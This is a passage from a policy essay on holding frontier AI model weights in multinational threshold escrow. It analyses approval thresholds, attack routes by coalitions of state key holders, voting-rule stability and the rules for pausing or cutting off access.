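The enclave also has to check which weights it loads. Its attestation covers the program, and a program built to load any model would load an altered one too. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend cryptographic signatures to confirm that a weights file matches the original. An escrow group could have its program accept only weights that six states have signed.

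### Would limited access reassure a state afraid of a cut-off?

A state that joined the escrow because it feared losing access might find these terms disappointing. It could use the model only up to a set limit, on machines in another country, and couldn't adapt it to its own needs. The other members could also decline to renew its licence. Anthropic's customers had better service than this in June 2026, but they lost it the evening the order arrived.

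The objection is strongest where the machines are abroad. Even if the group votes to keep a member's access, the host can cut the power or the network connection. Enclaves don't prevent this, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists attacks on availability among the things its design doesn't cover. The group could place machines in several countries so that no single host could end the service, but this would make a leak more likely, because each host state might try to break into the enclaves on its territory. If each host had a 5 percent chance of trying, the figure PTI uses for a dishonest insider, the chance that at least one would try would be 5 percent with one host, 19 percent with four and 37 percent with nine.

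Still, with a renewal quorum of five and hosts in several countries, no single government could cut off access as the United States did in June 2026. But no arrangement that leaves the other members in control can protect a state that expects most of the group to turn against it. That state needs a model of its own, and giving it one would require the same vote as any other release.

Members could also jointly distil a smaller student model from the escrowed one, add safeguards, and let each state keep a plaintext copy for essential services. A state that lost access to the main model could still run the student, on far fewer chips. But handing out the student is itself a release. The number of votes required should depend on what the student can do, so the group would have to test it for dangerous skills before voting. A student weak enough to release by a simple majority might be too weak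 to do the work that members most feared losing.

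## Setting thresholds for nine key holders, action by action

Suppose that nine states agree to hold a model in escrow and draft these rules:

| Action | Approvals needed |
|---|---|
| Release | 6 |
| Re-keying | 5 |
| Admission | 5 |
| Inference access | 4 |
| Destruction | 8 |

Each threshold is easy to defend by itself. The holders want wide agreement for anything they can't undo, and they don't want maintenance or everyday use to wait for six governments. But if the key devices and enclaves carry out every order that meets its threshold, four holders can certainly destroy the weights and may be able to obtain them.

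### Tracing the routes

The holders can find such problems before they sign:

1. List every action that can change who is able to use, copy or lose the weights.
2. Next to each action, write the fewest holders who can carry it out. This is normally the threshold in the rules, but holders can do some things, such as erasing their shares, without approval.
3. Take the actions in pairs. If the holders who carry out action A could then bring about action B by themselves, draw an arrow from A to B.
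4. Wherever an arrow runs from a lower number to a higher one, replace the higher number with the lower.
5. Repeat step 4 until no number changes. The results are the effective thresholds.

The repetition catches routes with several steps. Suppose four holders can declare an emergency, an emergency lets them approve enclave programs (which normally takes five), and a new program can export the weights (which normally takes six). A first pass might lower the number needed for release only from six to five. Once the number for programs has fallen to four, a second pass lowers the number for release to four as well.

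Listing the actions is the first step and the easiest to get wrong. The draft leaves out renewing access, suspending it, approving enclave programs, choosing host sites and changing the thresholds themselves. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), a design for guarding digital assets, groups refreshing shares, replacing members and updating policy into one operation, "Maintain". An escrow group should list the three separately, because refreshing shares gives nobody new power, while replacing members or updating policy can lead to a release.

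Budgets and appointments belong on the list too. In *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, Gafni (2025) argues that ordinary votes usually control spending, appointments and emergencies, and that these powers can make a stricter rule for constitutional changes "a dead letter". For example, if five holders appoint the only engineers who understand the enclave's code, the other four may end up approving whatever those engineers write.

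The group should then trace the routes again, counting the fewest holders who can prevent each action. L2BEAT, a site that assesses rollups (separate ledgers that record their results on the Ethereum blockchain), checks both forcing and blocking. To reach the middle of L2BEAT's three stages, a rollup must ensure that, bugs aside, nobody can force through an invalid withdrawal or block a valid one indefinitely without compromising at least 75 percent of its security council. L2BEAT's *Stages update* considers a mechanism that lets a designated party filter transactions. The council or the project's voters could revoke that power, but a minority of either could prevent the revocation, so L2BEAT concludes that the mechanism allows censorship when a minority fails.

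An escrow group can't pass the same test. With nine holders, 75 percent means that both decrypting and preventing decryption would have to take seven holders, but the two numbers add up to only ten. A rollup can pass because its users may be able to withdraw their money without the council's help, whereas nobody can decrypt the weights without the holders.

### Where the draft fails

The procedure finds these routes through the draft:

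| Result | Written threshold | Cheaper route | Approvals on that route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 6 | Re-key to a group with a lower threshold, then decrypt | 5 |
| Release | 6 | Admit a friendly state, which gives the sixth vote | 5, plus the new member |
| Release | 6 | Grant access through a program that exports the weights | 4 |
| A weaker copy of the model | None | Grant each other access and train on the answers | 4 |
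| Destruction | 8 | Erase four shares | 4 |

The admission route needs only one ally because the draft keeps the release threshold at six however large the group becomes.

The third route exists because the draft doesn't mention enclave programs, so officials might treat installing one as part of granting access. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a design in which one approval does both. The owner of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a model, approves an environment for running a service, and that approval lets the environment read the adapter in plaintext. The design therefore requires the approval to cover the model components and configuration of the complete service. If four holders could change a settings file without a vote, a program with no malicious code might still write the weights to the wrong place.

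If withdrawing access also took four approvals, one group of four could grant it while another withdrew it.

### A repaired set of rules

The repaired version requires six approvals for every action that gives somebody new power over the weights. It allows fewer for access that expires and for actions that only reduce somebody's power:

| Action | Threshold | Blocking number | Delay | Remaining weakness |
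|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 6 | 4 | 14 days, then a second count | Six holders can rebuild the key outside the enclave without waiting |
| Approve an enclave program or host site | 6 | 4 | 14 days; 2 for a security fix while access is paused | All six may miss the same flaw |
| Re-key to different holders or a new threshold | 6 | 4 | 14 days | Old shares may survive |
| Admit a member and raise the release threshold by one | 6 | 4 | 14 days | Four members can still destroy the key in a larger group |
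| Change a threshold, delay or usage limit | 6, or the new threshold if higher | 4, or fewer if the threshold is higher | 14 days | Six holders can ignore the rule and reshare the key |
| Refresh shares for the same holders and threshold | 3 | 4 | None | A holder that is offline needs the others to rebuild its share |
| Grant inference access for three months | 5 | 5 | None | Users can distil the model slowly |
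| Renew inference access each month | 5 | 5 for one member, 4 for everyone | None | A refusal takes over two months to end access |
| Pause access for three days | 2 | 8 | None | Holders may use pauses as threats |
| Remove an enclave program | 4 | 6 | None | If it is the only one approved, access stops at the next restart |
| Destroy the escrow | 4 | 6 | None possible | Nobody can prove that four holders have erased their shares |

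The repair doesn't raise the threshold for re-keying or admission above six, because six holders can already decrypt the weights. The table lists four as the destruction threshold, since the draft's eight was never enforceable. The treaty could still require six votes for an official order to erase all nine shares. Four holders who erased their shares without that order would then be breaking the treaty.

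Blocking some actions takes fewer holders than the formula *n* − *m* + 1 gives. A refresh order takes three approvals, so the formula gives seven, but four holders can stop the refresh by switching off their devices. Renewal has a similar problem. A server that restarts needs shares from six holders, so four who refuse can eventually shut down the model for everyone. Cutting off only one member takes five refusals. The group could prevent the general shutdown by letting enclaves pass the key to one another, but a break-in at one enclave might then spread to the rest.

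The usage limit has to apply to the enclave's total output as well as to each user. Otherwise five holders could grant access to a hundred friendly companies, each with its own allowance, and collect enough answers to train a copy quickly. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) includes a physical version of this limit. It requires systems that read the weights to run on isolated networks, each inside a single building, and any transfer above a fixed outbound rate to travel on encrypted physical media.

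A longer delay can't make up for fewer approvals of a release, although some blockchain systems make that trade for code changes. A proposal published on Goverland, a site for following votes in blockchain projects, says that nine of 12 members could change the Arbitrum rollup's code at once, while seven of the same 12 could do so after waits of 3, 7 and 3 days. The delay gives users time to withdraw their money if they dislike the change. States that oppose a release can't withdraw from its consequences, so letting five holders release the weights after a long enough wait would make the release threshold five.

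### One threshold or several

Requiring six approvals for everything would avoid most of this work, because no sequence of votes could then release the weights with fewer. With several thresholds, the five actions in the draft give 20 ordered pairs to check, and the 11 in the repaired table give 110. A single threshold also covers any action the drafters forgot. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes a similar argument for hardware. It proposes secure weight modules, devices that would hold a model's weights, partly because they would leave attackers far fewer ways to reach the weights.

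But a threshold high enough for a release can stall ordinary use. Suppose each of nine governments has an 80 percent chance of signing a monthly renewal on time, independently of the others. With a threshold of six, the renewal would succeed in 91 percent of months and fail about once a year. With a threshold of five, it would fail about once in four years, and with a threshold of eight, in more than half of all months.

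Under a single threshold of six, three-month licences renewed monthly would handle clerical delays, because a licence would lapse only after three failed renewals in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,600. They would help less during an election or a cyberattack that lasts for months, and they wouldn't help against deliberate refusals. Any four states could still cut off one rival and keep their own access.

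The idea that more important questions need larger majorities goes back at least to Rousseau. Separate thresholds for different actions can expose a disguised request. For example, Bybit's wallet would have rejected the false transfer if a code change had required more signatures than a payment. Separate thresholds are common in blockchain governance. In a system that the security company OpenZeppelin (2024) reviewed, two of eight "guardians" could extend the period for a veto, five could approve a software upgrade, and a separate council of 12 could freeze the system for up to 12 hours.

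In the same system, six council members could also approve an upgrade, which was then ready to proceed immediately, while one that five guardians approved had to wait 30 days. Somebody who wanted a harmful upgrade could therefore choose whichever group was easier to deceive, so both thresholds need checking.

The repaired table keeps most of the benefits of both approaches. Five of its 11 actions need six approvals, and the group can require six for any action it hasn't listed. It then has to check only whether each of the six actions with lower thresholds leads to one of those five, which leaves 30 pairs to check instead of 110. A single threshold of six can't fully replace the lower ones, because requiring six approvals to pause a compromised enclave would give a thief more time, and four holders can always destroy the key.

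### Would the group keep its own thresholds?

Members might later vote to change even well-designed rules. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) studies which voting rules a group would keep if it could vote to replace them. It treats a constitution as two vote thresholds, one for ordinary decisions and one for changing the first. The constitution is *self-stable* if no alternative to the first threshold has enough support under the second to replace it.

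Their example of an unstable pair comes from California. School bond measures there needed two thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered it to 55 percent and passed with 53.4 percent, too little to pass a bond even under the new rule. The draft for nine holders has the same flaw, because five of them could lower the release threshold of six by re-keying.

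In Barberà and Jackson's model, members choose a rule before they know which side they will be on in later votes. Each member independently favours a change with some probability and cares only about getting its way. Barberà and Jackson prove that a simple majority for ordinary decisions is always self-stable if changing the rule requires unanimity or, when the number of members is odd, all but one. For nine holders, that means five approvals for ordinary decisions and eight or nine to change that threshold. Any other fixed pair of thresholds is unstable for some groups.

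If this result applied directly to release, the nine holders should choose a threshold of five. Suppose that all nine are equally likely to favour a given release. If six turn out to favour it, each holder had a six-in-nine chance of being one of them, so each would have wanted the release to go ahead. The same is true if five favour it, but not if four do. All nine would therefore vote to lower a threshold of six to five.

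That reasoning gives equal weight to an unwanted release and to missing a wanted one. Barberà and Jackson note that members may care more about one outcome than the other. If an unwanted release is *r* times as bad as missing a wanted one, equally minded holders want the release to go ahead when the number in favour is more than *r* times the number against. Their preferred threshold then depends on *r*:

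| How much worse an unwanted release is (*r*) | Preferred threshold |
|---|---|
| From 0.8 to 1.25 times as bad | 5 |
| From 1.25 to 2 times | 6 |
| From 2 to 3.5 times | 7 |
| From 3.5 to 8 times | 8 |
| More than 8 times | 9 |

A state that thinks a mistaken release could be catastrophic should therefore want more than six approvals. But raising the threshold also reduces the number of holders needed to destroy the key, which the model leaves out. Six is a compromise between the two dangers, and a group whose developer keeps a reliable backup could reasonably choose seven.

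Gafni gives a reason to expect pressure to lower thresholds above six. His result covers any rule under which two of three blocs can't pass a decision together. Suppose the nine holders form three blocs of three, and exactly two blocs favour each proposal, with each pair occurring equally often. A threshold of seven blocks every proposal, so each bloc gets its way one time in three. A threshold of six passes every proposal, so each bloc gets its way two times in three. If unwanted releases are no worse than missed ones, all nine holders would vote to lower the threshold to six, even if the change required unanimity. They would keep it at seven if an unwanted release were more than twice as bad as a missed one.

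The other half of Barberà and Jackson's result, requiring eight or nine votes to change the rule, is harder to apply to a decryption key. Six holders can reshare the key without telling the other three, whereas voters in California can't amend the law by meeting privately. The six also have a reason to. Suppose six holders almost always favour release and three almost never do. In the model, the six would prefer a threshold of four and the three would prefer eight. The six can already release the weights together, but a threshold of four would let any four of them do it later, even after the other two had a change of government or changed their minds.

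If changing the release threshold takes approval from six of the nine holders, the threshold stays at six as long as at least four holders don't want it lower and at least four don't want it higher. Before signing, the group could estimate whether these conditions would hold by privately asking each government which threshold it would choose.

This test becomes less reliable as the group changes, because the model assumes fixed membership, equal votes and a single type of decision. Gafni allows unequal votes, and in one version of his model the only stable rule is a dictatorship, because any coalition big enough to change the rule can rewrite it in its own favour. Six holders who expelled the other three would do much the same.

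Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might accept a supermajority's power over individual members if they were unsure which of them it would be used against. Nine states of similar strength could accept that power for this reason, but the state that owns the leading model is less likely to, because it already knows that any vote to share the model would target it.

### Who can stop access

Under the repaired table, two holders can pause a member's access, and five can end it by refusing renewal. Members will disagree about those numbers because some are more afraid of losing the model and others of somebody misusing it.

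Suppose that each of the other eight holders has a 5 percent chance in a given year of refusing a member's renewal for a bad reason. Suppose also that when a member really is misusing the model, one holder notices and refuses, and each of the seven others finds the evidence convincing with a probability of 60 percent. The chances then depend on the number of refusals that ends access:

| Refusals that end access | Approvals to renew | Unfair cut-off, holders independent | Unfair cut-off, five others in a bloc | Real misuse ends |
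|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 34% | 19% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.6% | 5% | 98% |
| 5 | 5 | Under 0.01% | 5% | 71% |
| 6 | 4 | Under 0.01% | 0.7% | 42% |
| 8 | 2 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 3% |

If any one member can stop access, a state worried about misuse can act alone, but a state that depends on the model has a one-in-three chance each year of losing it unfairly. If stopping access instead requires near-unanimity, a state misusing the model needs only one ally to keep it, because their two signatures are enough to renew access.

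Near-unanimity also makes it hard to confirm that access has ended. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves an approval, but proving that nobody signed would probably take evidence from every device that holds a signing key. If two holders can keep the model running by signing, the other seven can't easily rule out that they have done so privately.

If the holders were independent, three or four refusals would look like the best choice, but the bloc column is the reason to require more. Five states that act together can meet any quorum up to five, so a member outside the bloc is much safer if ending access takes six refusals. Forethought's nine founders include such a bloc, the Five Eyes, and a founder outside it, such as Japan, might insist on six. Real misuse would then end only 42 percent of the time instead of 71. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which compares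 ways of keeping people's identities in escrow, describes the independence of quorum members appointed by the state as "institutional, not mathematical". The same caution applies to nine governments, some of which will be allies.

The threshold can be lower when the stop is temporary. *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025) recommends letting any single member of a rollup's security council delay withdrawals by one or two weeks, because collecting six of eight signatures might take too long when somebody finds a serious bug. The rollup Kinto also let individual members object, and according to L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update*, it was unsafe only if all eight council members failed to dispute a false record. A proof system handled the dispute, so one member could start it but not decide it. An escrow group has no proof system that can determine whether a government's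 use of a model counts as misuse, so the group has to vote, and the pause should be short.

A pause also does less harm if the member keeps a reduced service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that governed chips that miss a compliance check should lose some capabilities instead of shutting down. It also argues that revoking a licence should require authorisation from several parties, and cites a warning that a remote off-switch could deter even allied buyers. In the escrow, a paused member could keep a small allowance for essential services.

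The group also has to limit repeated pauses. If each holder may join one pause every three months, the eight holders other than the target can form four pairs and pause the target's access for at most 12 days in that time, compared with 24 days if one holder could order a pause alone. A member that can't tolerate 12 days of reduced service needs its own fallback model, because raising the pause threshold to five would leave the others with no quick way to respond to misuse.
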